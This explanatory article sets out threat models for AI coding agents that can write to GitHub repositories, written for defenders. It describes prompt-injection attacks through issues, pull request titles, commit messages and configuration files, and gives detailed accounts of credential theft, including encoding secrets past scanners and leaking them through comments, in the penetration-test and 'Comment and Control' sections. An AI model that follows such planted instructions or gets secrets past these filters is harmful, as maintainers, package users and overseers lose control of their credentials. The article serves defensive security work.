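# Threat models for AI coding agents that can write to a repository: what attackers want and how to rank it

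## What coding agents can do in a repository, and what a threat model is

An AI coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read a software project, edit its files, run commands, comment on other people's work and propose changes. The project is kept in a repository, which stores the code and its past versions. Many repositories are hosted on GitHub, a site where programmers also report bugs and discuss changes. Agents there now sort bug reports, review code and write it, often with nobody watching. To do this, they read text that strangers can write, and they hold credentials, which are keys, tokens or passwords that let the holder act on a system. Security engineers would rather keep these two things separate.

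How much harm this can cause depends on which steps of a project's workflow the agent takes part in and what it is allowed to do at each one.

### From issue to release

Most changes begin with an issue, a post that reports a fault or asks for a feature. Anyone with a GitHub account can open one in a public repository. Someone then writes the change on a branch, a version of the code kept separate from the main one. Project members push (upload) their branch to the repository itself, while outsiders work in a fork, their own copy of the repository. The author then opens a pull request, a proposed code change that others can review before someone merges it (accepts it into a branch, usually the main one).

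While people review a change, workflows test it. A workflow is an automated job defined in a repository file and triggered by an event, such as a new issue or pull request. It runs on a machine called a runner, which is usually temporary. After the merge, another workflow often builds the software and publishes it as a release or package, after which a bad change affects everyone who installs the software.

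GitHub gives each person in an organization's repository one of five roles, and its *Repository roles for organizations* lists what each role allows. Someone with the read role can open issues, send pull requests from a fork and submit reviews, though those reviews do not count toward required approvals. The triage role adds labelling, and closing or assigning other people's issues. The write role allows much more. Its holder can push code, give approvals that count, merge, edit and run workflows, change the secrets those workflows use, create releases and publish packages. Someone with the maintain role can also push to branches that an administrator has protected. Only an administrator can change the protection rules or merge into a protected branch without an approving review.

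Agents can now act at nearly every one of these points. GitHub sells its own agents under the name Copilot, and its *About Copilot automations* describes agents that start when someone opens an issue or pull request, when someone pushes new code to a pull request, or on a schedule. In August, GitHub added comments as a trigger (*Trigger Copilot automations with comments*, 2026). These automations are available only in private and internal repositories. By default they ignore events from people without write access, though the person who sets one up can change that default.

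Humans used to do the approving and merging, but some Copilot features can now do both. The Copilot cloud agent, which writes code on GitHub's own machines, can do neither, according to GitHub's guide to its risks. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option for administrators to count the review agent's approval toward the number a repository requires. The option is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and new code on the pull request cancels the approval. Another feature, Agent Merge, fixes whatever blocks a pull request and merges it as soon as the rules allow, according to GitHub's documentation. An older feature without AI, described in GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request*, can be switched on to complete a merge once the required reviews and checks have passed.

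Suppose a repository requires one approval, accepts Copilot's, and allows auto-merge. Once someone with write access enables auto-merge on a pull request, it can reach the main branch without any human having read the code. Somebody has to choose each of these settings, so no project is configured this way by default. But whether a human reviews everything depends on a repository's settings, which can change, so anyone judging the risk has to check the current ones.

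### What "write access" covers

The term "write access" covers at least seven capabilities of a coding agent, which differ enormously in what an attacker could do with them.

| Power | Lowest GitHub role that holds it | GitHub's hosted Copilot agents |
|---|---|---|
| Commenting | Read | Yes |
| Pushing to a side branch | Write | Yes, to a single branch |
| Pushing to the main branch | Write; maintain if the branch is protected | No direct pushes |
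| Approving, where approval counts | Write | After an administrator turns it on |
| Merging | Write | Through Agent Merge or auto-merge, once a user turns it on |
| Editing workflows | Write | Can propose edits in a pull request |
| Publishing | Write | No publish token unless someone supplies one |

A publish token is a credential that lets its holder release new versions of a package or extension. Package registries outside GitHub issue their own tokens, so permission to publish a project may depend on a secret that GitHub roles don't cover.

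Even an agent's weaker powers can do harm. A comment on a public issue can leak stolen data. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), an account of how the company secures agents in workflows, describes a manipulated agent that encodes secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. Pushing to a side branch doesn't change what users install, but a workflow may run the code on that branch with access to credentials. GitHub therefore treats its cloud agent like an outside contributor, and workflows wait until a person approves them. Since March, administrators have been able to turn off this wait, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). GitHub warns in its settings guide that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. Editing workflows is the clearest case of one power leading to another, because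 whoever edits a workflow decides what runs on a machine that holds the project's credentials. GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the folder that contains workflow files.

Roles are only one way to grant access. Each workflow run also gets a temporary credential called the job token (GITHUB_TOKEN on GitHub), and the workflow's author can individually set which actions and resources it permits, known as its scope. In GitHub's example, a job can read the code and write to issues and pull requests, but do nothing else. An agent with that token and an agent with a maintainer's personal token both have "write access", even though what they can do may differ.

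### Four roles for an agent

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, a study of hidden text addressed to agents on GitHub, Nakibly and Babo (2026) distinguish four roles by what an agent reads and what it can do.

Issue triage agents label new issues, spot duplicates and set priorities. They need permission to label and comment, but not to change code. Code review agents read a proposed change along with its title and description, then comment, and some can approve or request changes. CI agents, the study's term for agents inside an automated workflow, have a shell, which runs arbitrary commands, and whatever tokens and secrets the workflow's environment contains. CI stands for continuous integration, the practice of building and testing every change automatically. Code-writing agents read issues and files to implement changes, so they need at least permission to push to a branch.

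An agent's actual permissions can be much wider than its job requires. A triage agent only needs to pick labels, but it usually runs from a workflow, and if its setup includes a shell and a job token with broad scope, it can also push code. Nakibly and Babo note that agents in all four roles commonly hold a GitHub token, and that many of them start on events any account can trigger.

### Three places where an agent runs

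On a developer's machine, an agent runs under the developer's account. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode that asks before it edits a file or runs most commands, but interactive terminal sessions now start in an automatic mode, where a second model reviews actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. Anthropic acknowledges that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user can. Copilot's command-line agent also asks first and keeps to the current folder, though GitHub's *Application card* says that people who run it in autonomous mode typically grant it full permissions. The developer's files include some unrelated to the task, such as SSH keys, which log the developer in to other machines. InfoQ (2025) reports Anthropic's example that, without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out these keys. Anthropic offers a sandbox that restricts file and network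 access, but users have to configure it.

A runner holds fewer personal files and more project secrets. GitHub says that everything in a workflow shares one trust domain by default, so an agent with a shell can search configuration files, logs and the memory of neighbouring processes for credentials. The job token has a short credential lifetime and works only in one repository. GitHub creates a new token for each job, and it expires when the job ends, after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners. Workflows triggered by a pull request from a fork get read-only permissions by default. In GitHub's stricter Agentic Workflows, the agent has no secrets and cannot write at all. It submits requests for actions such as posting a comment or opening a pull request. After it exits, separate jobs check each request against a list of permitted actions and a limit on their number before carrying it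 out. The workflow's author decides how much to allow, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs* allows configurations that merge pull requests automatically.

In a vendor's hosted environment, the vendor sets the starting limits. Copilot's cloud agent gets a temporary machine behind a firewall, access to one repository, and only the secrets that someone has placed in an environment meant for it. Anthropic's hosted sessions keep the user's GitHub credential outside the virtual machine, which holds only a short-lived credential for that session. A proxy server adds the GitHub credential to each request. An attacker who broke into the machine would not find the GitHub credential, but one who steers the agent doesn't need it, because the proxy adds it to the agent's pushes. InfoQ described the proxy in 2025 as checking that a session pushed only to its configured branch, but according to Anthropic's current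 documentation, the repository's protection rules determine which branches a session can push to. Those rules don't stop the session if the connected user can bypass them. An administrator who connects an account with bypass rights therefore lets the session push to the main branch, perhaps without realizing it.

Hosted agents can also keep working after the first task. Anthropic offers a setting that lets Claude watch a pull request, read new review comments and failed checks, and push fixes by itself. Each new comment gives Claude more text written by someone else.

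### Prompt injection

That text matters because of prompt injection: someone plants instructions in text that a model reads as data, and the model follows them.

Nakibly and Babo found a mild example. One account filed the same issue in eleven of its own repositories, with a passage that GitHub does not display to human readers. The passage instructed any agent that picked up the issue to star all of the account's repositories (a star is roughly a "like"), follow the account and fork the repository before fixing the problem. A developer who sent an agent to work on the issue would have wanted the fix, but an agent that followed the instructions would also have taken these other steps from the developer's account, without the developer's permission.

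A language model can't reliably tell instructions from untrusted text because it receives both through a single channel. The vendor's rules, the user's task and a stranger's issue all arrive as one long sequence of tokens (fragments of words), and the model computes its next output from the whole sequence. With a database, a careful programmer can send the command through one channel and a customer's name through another, so the database never executes the name. Training makes a model more likely to favour some parts of the sequence over others, and developers help by putting markers around untrusted text. Nakibly and Babo did this when they used models to classify text that attackers might have written. They wrapped the text in markers, removed any forged copies of the markers, and told the model never to follow instructions inside them. These precautions are sensible, but the last is itself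 an instruction in the same sequence, and the model may not always follow it.

Another difficulty, which better training might not remove, is that a code-writing agent is supposed to do what the issue asks. An instruction like "Fix the crash described below" makes a stranger's words the specification, and the agent has to judge which of the requests in it belong to the job. It cannot judge this from the wording alone. A project may configure its own triage agent to skip an issue, but an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking it.

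Vendors filter some of the text that reaches their agents. GitHub removes hidden text, such as HTML comments, from an issue before passing it to its cloud agent, and it leaves out comments written by people without write access. But when a maintainer assigns a stranger's issue to the agent, the agent still reads the issue's visible text. Attackers can also plant text in files. In configuration-file injection, they put it in a file that the agent loads as trusted project guidance.

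### What a threat model is

The Threat Modeling Manifesto defines threat modeling as analysing a representation of a system to identify concerns about its security and privacy. Most people begin with the four questions in Shostack's (2024) *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*: what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, how to respond, and whether the team did the job well. For an agent that strangers may try to manipulate, the first two questions break down into what is worth protecting, who might attack it and how, and which outcomes matter most. The answers make up the threat model, and the choice of defences depends on them.

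The word "threat" is a poor fit here because it has more than one meaning. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* explains it as an action that can cause harm, and adds that parts of the security field use it for the attacker. "Goal", "technique" and "vulnerability" are safer terms. A goal is the outcome an attacker wants, a technique is a means of getting it, and a vulnerability is the weakness that lets the technique work. With the bait issue, the goal was stars and followers, the technique was prompt injection through hidden text, and the vulnerability was an agent that would follow instructions in an issue while holding a credential that could give stars. Removing the hidden text stops that technique, but the attacker still has the same goal and can try again with visible text. Someone who wants the job token could also use the same technique.

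Published threat models often blur this. GitHub names three classes of risk for its hosted agents: data leaks, confusion over who directed an action, and prompt injection. This is a reasonable checklist for an engineer choosing controls, but it doesn't work for ranking threats, because a leak is an outcome and injection is a technique, and an injected agent that leaks a token belongs under both. The threat model for Agentic Workflows assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, regardless of who directed it. This is a cautious basis for a design, but it leaves out who the attackers are and what they want, so a maintainer with limited time couldn't use it to decide what to fix first.

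For a triage agent with shell access on a runner in a public project, the things worth protecting are the job token, any other secrets in the workflow's environment, and the accuracy of the labels. Anyone with a GitHub account can attack by opening an issue that contains instructions for the agent. One attacker might want the agent to post the token in a public comment, while another might only want a rival's bug report closed as a duplicate. If the token can push code, its theft ranks first. If the token can only change labels and comments, theft of the other secrets on the runner moves up the list. If there are no other secrets either, the worst an attacker can do with the agent's credentials is disrupt the issue tracker.

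## Listing what the agent can reach and who can influence it

The worst that could happen with the triage agent depends on what its job token permits and which other secrets are on the runner. A threat model starts by collecting such facts in two tables. The first lists everything the agent can read, change or send. The second lists every text the agent reads and who can write it. A prompt injection needs something in the first table that the attacker wants and a text in the second that the attacker can write.

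Each deployment needs its own pair of tables, because the same agent can reach different things on a laptop and on a runner. In the example below, the public project now also uses its triage agent to review pull requests. The agent still has a shell and runs in a GitHub workflow.

### What the agent can reach

The machine the agent runs on is a better starting point than the workflow file, which declares what the job token permits. A maintainer can run the workflow on a harmless task and record what a program with the agent's rights finds there: files, running processes, network connections, and environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts). Every credential gets a row in the list, even if nobody intended the agent to use it. Some will belong to the harness, the software around the model that gathers its text and runs its tools.

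| Within reach | What the agent could do with it | Intended? | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues, labels, comments | Read, change, publish text | Yes | Job token's scope |
| Project code | Read; change if the job token can push | Reading only | Job token's scope, branch protection |
| Job token | Anything its scope permits | Only through the agent's tools | Workflow file, files on the runner |
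| Model provider's key | Run up charges | No, the harness uses it | Environment variables, other processes |
| Other workflow secrets | Read and send elsewhere | No | Environment variables, configuration files, logs |
| Shared build cache | Read; plant files for later runs if writable | No | Event that starts the workflow |
| Connected tools | Whatever each tool's credential permits | Partly | Each tool's settings |
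| Internet | Send out any of the above | Only to fetch documentation | Network rules |

A list of only the permissions in the workflow file would omit most of these rows. It also wouldn't show that the agent may be able to read the job token. When Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked live workflows for *GitInject*, they found that GitHub's standard checkout step, which copies the project's code to the runner, leaves the token in a file there unless the workflow turns this off. An agent that can read files can then read the token, even if none of its tools needs it.

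The cache is easier to miss because it isn't a credential. It stores files from one workflow run so that later runs start faster, and several workflows may share it. In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, the security blogger adnanthekhan (2024) describes how a job that runs strangers' code can exploit this even with a read-only token and no secrets. The job can push legitimate entries out of the cache and replace them with its own, which a workflow with more privileges later loads. Some of these jobs looked like false alarms when adnanthekhan's scanner flagged them. Isbarov and colleagues cite a case involving Cline, another coding agent, in which an attacker combined prompt injection with a poisoned cache.

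GitHub has since closed the most direct route. Its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced in June that workflows can no longer write to the main branch's cache when they start from an event that outsiders can trigger. But the restriction depends on the event, not on what the agent reads. An agent that works through new issues on a nightly schedule seems to keep its writable cache, even though outsiders wrote every issue.

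Connected tools need their own rows in the table because they can get around limits on the agent itself. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside data and services. GitHub lets MCP traffic bypass the firewall around its hosted coding agent, so a table that recorded only the firewall's rules would not show everywhere data can go.

On a laptop, the list depends on what the developer has installed and logged in to. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes flaws in the Copilot extension for VS Code that could have leaked local GitHub tokens and sensitive files without the user's confirmation. GitHub fixed the flaws, but the tokens and files are still on the machine, so they belong in the table.

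### What the agent reads

The second table is harder to complete because harnesses collect some text without users seeing it. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined twelve harnesses in *What's in Your Agent's Context?* and confirmed 282 separate sources of text, between 15 and 41 for each harness. Only about a quarter were instruction and memory files. The rest included settings, descriptions of installed tools, and details of the working folder. The version of Claude Code in the study loaded the five most recent commit messages, which are the notes programmers attach to saved changes. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, loaded the names of files and folders. A pull request with harmless code could therefore carry instructions in a commit message or a file name.

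| Text | Who can write it | Can it change after a check? | Authority it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues, comments, pull request descriptions | Anyone with a GitHub account | Yes, by editing | That of the user's request if pasted into the prompt, otherwise low |
| Code and documentation in a pull request | Its author | Yes, by pushing again | Low |
| Commit messages, file names | The pull request's author | Yes, by pushing again | High in some harnesses |
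| Configuration file on the main branch | People who can push or merge there, and authors of merged changes | Only by another push or merge | High |
| Configuration file in a pull request | Its author | Yes, by pushing again | High if the harness loads it |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's publisher | Yes, through an update | Often high |
| Output of tests and other commands | Authors of the code that ran, including outside packages | Yes, through a new version | Low |
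| Web pages | The site's owner | Yes | Low |

Vendors rarely publish such a list. Li and colleagues want them to supply one with each agent, much as some software makers list the components in their products. Until then, defenders can use the study's method, which is to put a random string in each text the harness might load, start the agent, and search for the string in the requests the harness sends to the model. Even a careful search will miss some sources. The researchers' automated tool found 66 of the 72 sources they had listed by hand for two harnesses, which took them 40 hours.

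The third column is included because a maintainer's check is not always enough. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, adnanthekhan describes a flaw in Copilot's coding agent that GitHub fixed in July 2025. A stranger could file a reasonable issue, wait for a maintainer to assign it to the agent, and change the text before the agent read it, so that the agent acted on text the maintainer had not approved.

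The "who" column can use the five levels of trust in GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*: "merged" for content on the main branch, "approved" for content from owners, members and collaborators, "unapproved" for contributors, "none" for accounts with no history, and "blocked". A workflow's author sets a minimum level, and the filter withholds everything below it. For triage, GitHub Next suggests "unapproved", which excludes unknown accounts but also hides genuine bug reports from first-time users. The filter covers what the agent fetches through GitHub's MCP server and command-line tool. It apparently doesn't cover files that the checkout step has already copied to the runner, the most important of which is the configuration file.

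### Why a configuration file carries more authority

A harness assigns a role to each piece of text it passes to the model. OpenAI's models use five roles, which are, from highest to lowest, system, developer, user, assistant and tool. OpenAI trains the models to favour the higher role when instructions conflict. Text that an agent fetches with a tool usually gets a low role. Configuration files get a higher one. Li and colleagues found that Cline, OpenCode and several other harnesses put these files in the system role, while Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and Claude Code put them in the user role.

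A pull request's description can also end up in the user role if the workflow pastes it into the prompt, so the role can't be the whole explanation. How the text is presented also matters. According to Isbarov and colleagues, Anthropic's review workflow instructs Claude to "always read and follow" the project's CLAUDE.md, whereas the description is part of the material under review. The model may still disregard CLAUDE.md. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) points out that Anthropic describes the file as context, not enforced configuration.

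This arrangement would be reasonable if only maintainers could write the file, but contributors can also supply one through a pull request. To review a pull request, a workflow typically copies the proposed version of the project to the runner. The harness starts in that folder and loads any configuration files it finds before the model begins its review. If the pull request adds or edits one of these files, the harness loads the contributor's version, even though nobody has merged it. The contributor can therefore give instructions to the model that is reviewing their change.

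A model can learn to treat instructions in a description as untrusted. It has much less information for judging whether to trust a configuration file, because the harness presents the contributor's file exactly as it would present the owner's. The model can still refuse instructions in the file because of their content.

A check for new CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md files should cover subfolders and override files as well as the main folder. Li and colleagues found that Gemini CLI searched subfolders for such files, and that Codex used an override file in place of the project's ordinary one, so a contributor could displace the maintainers' review rules without editing them. Both vendors have released versions meant to reduce these risks, so the table should record what the installed version does.

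A malicious configuration file can also reach the main branch through a project template, a compromised third-party package, an insider or a stolen account. Every later run then loads it, including runs that don't involve a pull request.

### Attackers by starting access

The second table gives a practical way to classify attackers, by which texts they can write before the attack begins.

Almost anyone can create a GitHub account and write issues, comments and pull requests on a public project, so any harm a stranger can cause deserves attention first. A contributor has the same permissions, but their history with the project gets their text past a filter set to "unapproved" and may also lead to a quicker review.

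The publisher of a tool or extension can influence the agent without touching the repository. *AgentBouncer* (2026) lists among its threats tools that behave differently from their descriptions and compromised packages whose code runs when the agent does something routine, such as testing the project. Someone with write access can edit the configuration file and the workflows directly, at least on some branches, so they may not need to inject a prompt.

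An attacker who steals an account gains its permissions and its reputation. GitHub Next acknowledges that its filter would label malicious comments from a stolen maintainer account as "approved". Controls based on who wrote a text don't help here, so the defence has to come from limits in the first table.

These categories assume that the project's maintainers are honest. When a developer downloads an unfamiliar project and opens it with an agent, the attacker may be a maintainer. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) includes this case.

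### Two published classifications

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, January 2026) surveys the research and proposes three levels of attacker. A content injector can place text in repositories or on web pages. A tool publisher can also release tools and extensions, and a network attacker can also intercept traffic. The survey sorts their objectives into five classes: stealing data, inserting malicious code, gaining further privileges, disrupting work, and keeping influence after the session ends (persistence).

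Four months later, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) described two tests that their team at IBM carried out in 2025. In a penetration test, security staff attack a system with permission. The first test covered an assistant that diagnoses GitHub issues and writes fixes once a developer tags them. The team considered two actors: a "GitHub Contributor", who can only view code and open issues, like the stranger above, and a "GitHub Owner", who has write access to a repository registered with the assistant.

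That repository may belong to the attacker. A customer who registers their own project becomes its Owner and can use it to attack the service they share with every other customer.

The IBM team grouped attackers' objectives by target. An attacker targeting a repository might want a fix that introduces a fault, a hidden weakness that harms downstream projects, or confidential data. An attacker targeting the company that hosts the agent might want to run code on its machines or steal secrets from them. The survey's classes don't separate these victims, although a maintainer and a hosting company would rank the same attack differently. But the IBM list leaves out disruption and malicious tool publishers.

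Neither scheme is enough alone. The survey has no category for insiders or stolen accounts, and two of its five objectives, further privileges and persistence, are usually means to something else. It also assumes that attackers cannot directly modify the system prompt, the instructions that a vendor builds into an agent. That restriction offers less protection than it seems to, because some harnesses place project files and commit messages in the same top-ranking role. The survey's totals are also inconsistent, with 42 attack techniques and 18 defences in the abstract but 31 and 12 in the introduction. The most useful approach combines the survey's broader list of objectives with IBM's practice of identifying who is harmed.

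### What the penetration testers found

The testers compromised the issue assistant from the weaker starting position. When an issue's error report contradicted the code, the assistant often treated the report as correct. A stranger could report a made-up error, and the assistant would change its own copy of the project to match the report, then propose a fix based on it. Attackers could practice on their own repositories first, and the assistant's detailed comments on failed attempts helped them improve.

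The development team had treated the tag as consent to anything the agent then did. But the testers hid instructions in an issue so that GitHub's normal view showed only blank space, while the assistant received the full text. A developer who read the issue carefully before adding the tag would have approved instructions they couldn't see.

The assistant could run only commands from an approved list, but some of those commands could start other programs, so an attacker could use an issue to run arbitrary code on the hosting platform. The testers then found that the assistant's container, which should have isolated it from other systems, could reach cloud storage holding copies of other customers' repositories. A list of the assistant's GitHub permissions would not have included that storage. The company's monitoring didn't raise an alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

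The second test covered a platform for building agents, where any user could run code on the hosting machines. The model flagged one piece of code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway, and a debugging feature let users run code without involving the model. Files also persisted between containers, so one user might have found another's data.

The paper gives no success rates. The issue assistant used open models from 2025, so how easily it was fooled is little evidence about current models. The testers also had the source code, although they believe a determined attacker could have succeeded without it. Their findings about storage, containers and permitted commands don't depend on the model. A better model might refuse more attacks, but any attack that succeeded would have the same reach.

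### GitHub's threat models

GitHub's six rules for its hosted agents respond to three concerns it names: leaked data, unclear responsibility, and prompt injection. Three of the rules apply to the first table. The agent should run behind a firewall, receive only the sensitive information it needs, and make no irreversible change without a human. Two apply to the second table. Maintainers should be able to see all the text that guides the agent, and the agent should take context only from authorized users. The last rule is to attribute every action to both the agent and the person who started it, which helps an investigation but doesn't limit the agent.

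The rules don't stop visible instructions in a stranger's issue from reaching the agent once an authorized user assigns it the issue. The rule on irreversible changes mainly covers code, but leaking a secret is also irreversible, unlike opening a bad pull request, which a maintainer can close.

GitHub designed its Agentic Workflows on the assumption that the agent will misbehave. In the worst case described in GitHub's *Security Architecture*, an attacker fully controls the agent's container and tries to interfere with other components, communicate through unintended channels and misuse the permitted ones. A designer who assumes this doesn't need to predict which prompt injections will work, but does have to isolate the agent, withhold secrets from it and check the changes it requests.

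The design still relies on trusted components, including the runner's operating system, the firewall, and the configuration that grants permissions and tokens. If a maintainer supplies a token with too much scope, the later checks don't correct the mistake. GitHub warns that the proxy holding the model provider's key doesn't authenticate individual programs in the agent's container. Malicious code there might therefore use the model at the project's expense without reading the key, so the first table needs separate entries for "can use" and "can read".

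The design mostly doesn't address bad judgment within permitted limits. If a workflow allows the agent to add labels, an attacker could get the agent to mark a serious bug as a duplicate without exceeding any permission. GitHub uses a second model to check the agent's output for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations, but a plausible wrong label is none of these. The second model also reads material that the attacker may have influenced, so it could be manipulated in the same way.

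The threat model for Apache Magpie, a framework for using agents in software projects, lists what it assumes can be trusted, including the model provider and the harness's sandbox. It also rules out merging without a human. A maintainer can add a similar note beneath the two tables and review it whenever the project changes a setting or connects a new tool.

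## Stealing credentials

An attacker who gets instructions into the triage agent can direct what it does with its job token or have it hand the token over. Stealing the token is usually more useful. Directing the agent works only while the session lasts, and the model must comply with each step and the harness must allow it. To steal the token, the attacker needs the model to comply only once, and can then use the token from another computer, with any software, at a convenient time. The harness's list of approved commands no longer applies, although limits that GitHub enforces, such as branch protection, still do.

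This is possible because most credentials are bearer secrets, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes tying agents' credentials to particular hardware, lists this as one of four weaknesses that recur in published incidents. Another is that services can't tell an agent's actions from those of its human user, so a thief's activity may look like ordinary work by either.

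Theft has drawbacks for the attacker too. A stolen token may expire before anyone uses it, and some hosted agents never have the credential on their machine, so an attacker can't steal it from there and can only steer the agent.

### What each credential opens

The table below covers the credentials most often within an agent's reach on a runner or a laptop. They include the key the agent needs to contact its model provider. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) points out that the agent can leak this key too.

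| Credential | What it opens | Who pays for its abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Job token | One repository, within the token's scope | The project, and its users if the token can change code |
| Model API key | The model provider's service | The owner of the provider account |
| Cloud key | Servers, storage and databases within its permissions | The account's owner, and people whose data is stored there |
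| Publish token | New releases of a package or extension | Everyone who installs a bad release, and the publisher |
| SSH key | Machines, and often repositories, that accept the key | The developer and the owners of those machines |
| Personal access token | Every repository within its scope | The developer and the organizations that own the repositories |

The job token is the most restricted of the GitHub credentials. It works in only one repository, and most events it causes don't start new workflows, so a thief who pushes code with it won't normally trigger the project's release workflow. The exceptions are two events for starting workflows on request, which a thief can use if the token's scope allows it.

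A personal access token belongs to a person and can cover many repositories. Workflow authors sometimes add one because the job token can't access a second repository. GitHub suggests using a GitHub App instead, which issues short-lived tokens with narrower permissions.

When an attacker steals a publish token, most of the harm falls on users who install the malicious release. These users had no say in whether the maintainers put the token on the same runner as the agent. A threat model limited to harm to the project will underrate this theft.

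Connected tools bring more credentials. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. A survey of public GitHub found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files in 2025, of which 2,117 were valid.

Many of these secrets end up in environment variables. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), which examines skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent, explains that environment variables attract thieves because they hold the secrets of several services in one place and reading them leaves no trace in the file system. An investigator who checks only which files the agent opened could miss the theft. The same paper describes ClawHavoc, a campaign in which malicious skills collected API keys, SSH keys, saved browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

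### How a theft proceeds

For a theft to work, the agent has to process the attacker's text, read a secret, get it past any filters, and put it somewhere the attacker can see. A defender can interrupt any of these steps, but some controls are much more reliable than others.

The earliest control is to limit who can start the agent. In tests by Isbarov and colleagues, a filter that accepted pull requests only from trusted authors stopped all nine attacks, but it left outside contributors without automated review. A project can instead have a maintainer approve each outsider's run, though the maintainer can miss hidden text.

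Next, the agent has to read the secret. Copies may exist in a file, an environment variable and the memory of another program, so hiding one may not be enough. Gemini CLI removes its model key from the environment of commands the agent runs, but the program that starts those commands keeps a copy. Isbarov and colleagues recovered the key from that program in every run, on three Gemini models, when they put their instructions in a configuration file. The same instructions in a pull request description always failed. To make the key available, they had switched the workflow to a trigger that gives secrets to pull requests from forks, an option Google documents with a security warning.

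The strongest control at this stage is to keep the secret out of the agent's reach, as the proxy in Agentic Workflows does with the model key. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues for a vault that uses a secret on the agent's behalf without showing it to the model. GitHub acknowledges that removing all secrets comes at the expense of usefulness, since coding agents need broad access to compilers, scripts and the repository.

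Simpler measures also help. Isbarov and colleagues tested nine attacks, four of which were credential thefts. Telling the checkout step not to save the job token stopped three of the four thefts and didn't interfere with any of five ordinary review tasks. Every project can make that one-line change, with or without an agent. Removing the agent's shell commands stopped all four thefts, but one of the five review tasks needed a shell and failed. The researchers caution that other routes to the secrets may remain.

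Filters are the weakest control. GitHub masks known secrets in workflow logs but warns that this is "not guaranteed", because a secret can be transformed in many ways. If an agent encodes a key, the filter won't find it. The runner also masks only the secrets that the current job uses. GitHub separately recognizes some common kinds of credential, including database connection strings, several Azure keys and its own tokens, but no such list can cover every service. All this masking applies only to logs, so comments need a separate check.

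Scanning the repository can also miss secrets because, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), scanners examine stored files, while an agent may leak a secret in temporary output. Masking and scanning are still worth having because they catch accidents and careless attackers.

Last, the secret has to reach the attacker. In a public repository, comments, commits, pull requests and workflow logs can all carry it, and the agent needs some of these to do its job. A firewall can block connections to unknown servers, but it can't block GitHub without stopping the agent's work. Agentic Workflows check each write the agent requests, but how much this helps depends on what the agent may write. A triage agent that can only choose among ten labels has almost no room to leak a long key, unlike one that writes free-form comments.

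### The Comment and Control attacks

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published *Comment And Control*, which describes how attackers could steal credentials from three vendors' agents. Guan found the first flaw alone and worked on the others with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. The title plays on "command and control", the infrastructure attackers use to direct hijacked machines. These attacks needed no such infrastructure because GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen secrets.

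| Agent | Entry point | Secrets exposed | Exit channel | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Pull request title | Anthropic API key, job token | Review comment, workflow log | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Issue title and comments | Gemini API key | Public issue comment | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
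| Copilot agent (GitHub) | Hidden text in an issue | Job token, Copilot token, two other credentials | File committed to a pull request | Called it a known limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions |

Anthropic's tool reviews pull requests for security flaws. It copied each pull request's title directly into the prompt, set no limits on Claude's tools, and passed on every environment variable. Claude followed the instructions in the title and reported the credentials as a security finding. The credentials also appeared in the workflow log, which few maintainers read but an attacker could check. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Guan's first submission, in October 2025, only ran a harmless command. Anthropic asked whether the method could steal tokens, and Guan showed that it could.

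Anthropic rated the flaw critical and blocked the command Guan had used to inspect running programs. Guan objects that other commands can get the same information and that a review tool should have only the few commands it needs. He didn't attempt a full bypass after the change, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. In its updated documentation, Anthropic says people should use the tool only on trusted pull requests and recommends requiring approval for all external contributors. This advice offers better protection than the block does.

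The attackers added a section falsely labeled as trusted content to the issue, and Gemini followed it over its safety instructions. Google responded by adding more instructions, which may make Gemini refuse more often. But Guan told SecurityWeek that the agent kept the same tools, so an attacker who found wording that worked could have done as much as before.

The Copilot attack had more to get past. Someone first had to assign the issue to the agent, and they would have seen only an innocent request, because GitHub's normal view hid the instructions. GitHub had also added three protections around the model:

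- A filter removed sensitive environment variables from the agent's shell, but other programs on the machine still had them, and the shell could inspect those programs.
- A scanner searched for secrets before the agent pushed its commit. It looked for the usual beginnings of GitHub tokens, which encoding had changed.
- A firewall limited outside connections but had to allow GitHub, where the attacker could collect the committed file.

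GitHub first closed Guan's report, saying it knew of the issue and couldn't reproduce it. It reopened the report after Guan used the agent's own code to show that its designers had meant to prevent this kind of exposure. GitHub now removes hidden text from issues, which should block instructions hidden there, though visible ones can still get through. In March, GitHub had also published a roadmap that included secrets with narrower scope and a firewall for workflows, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

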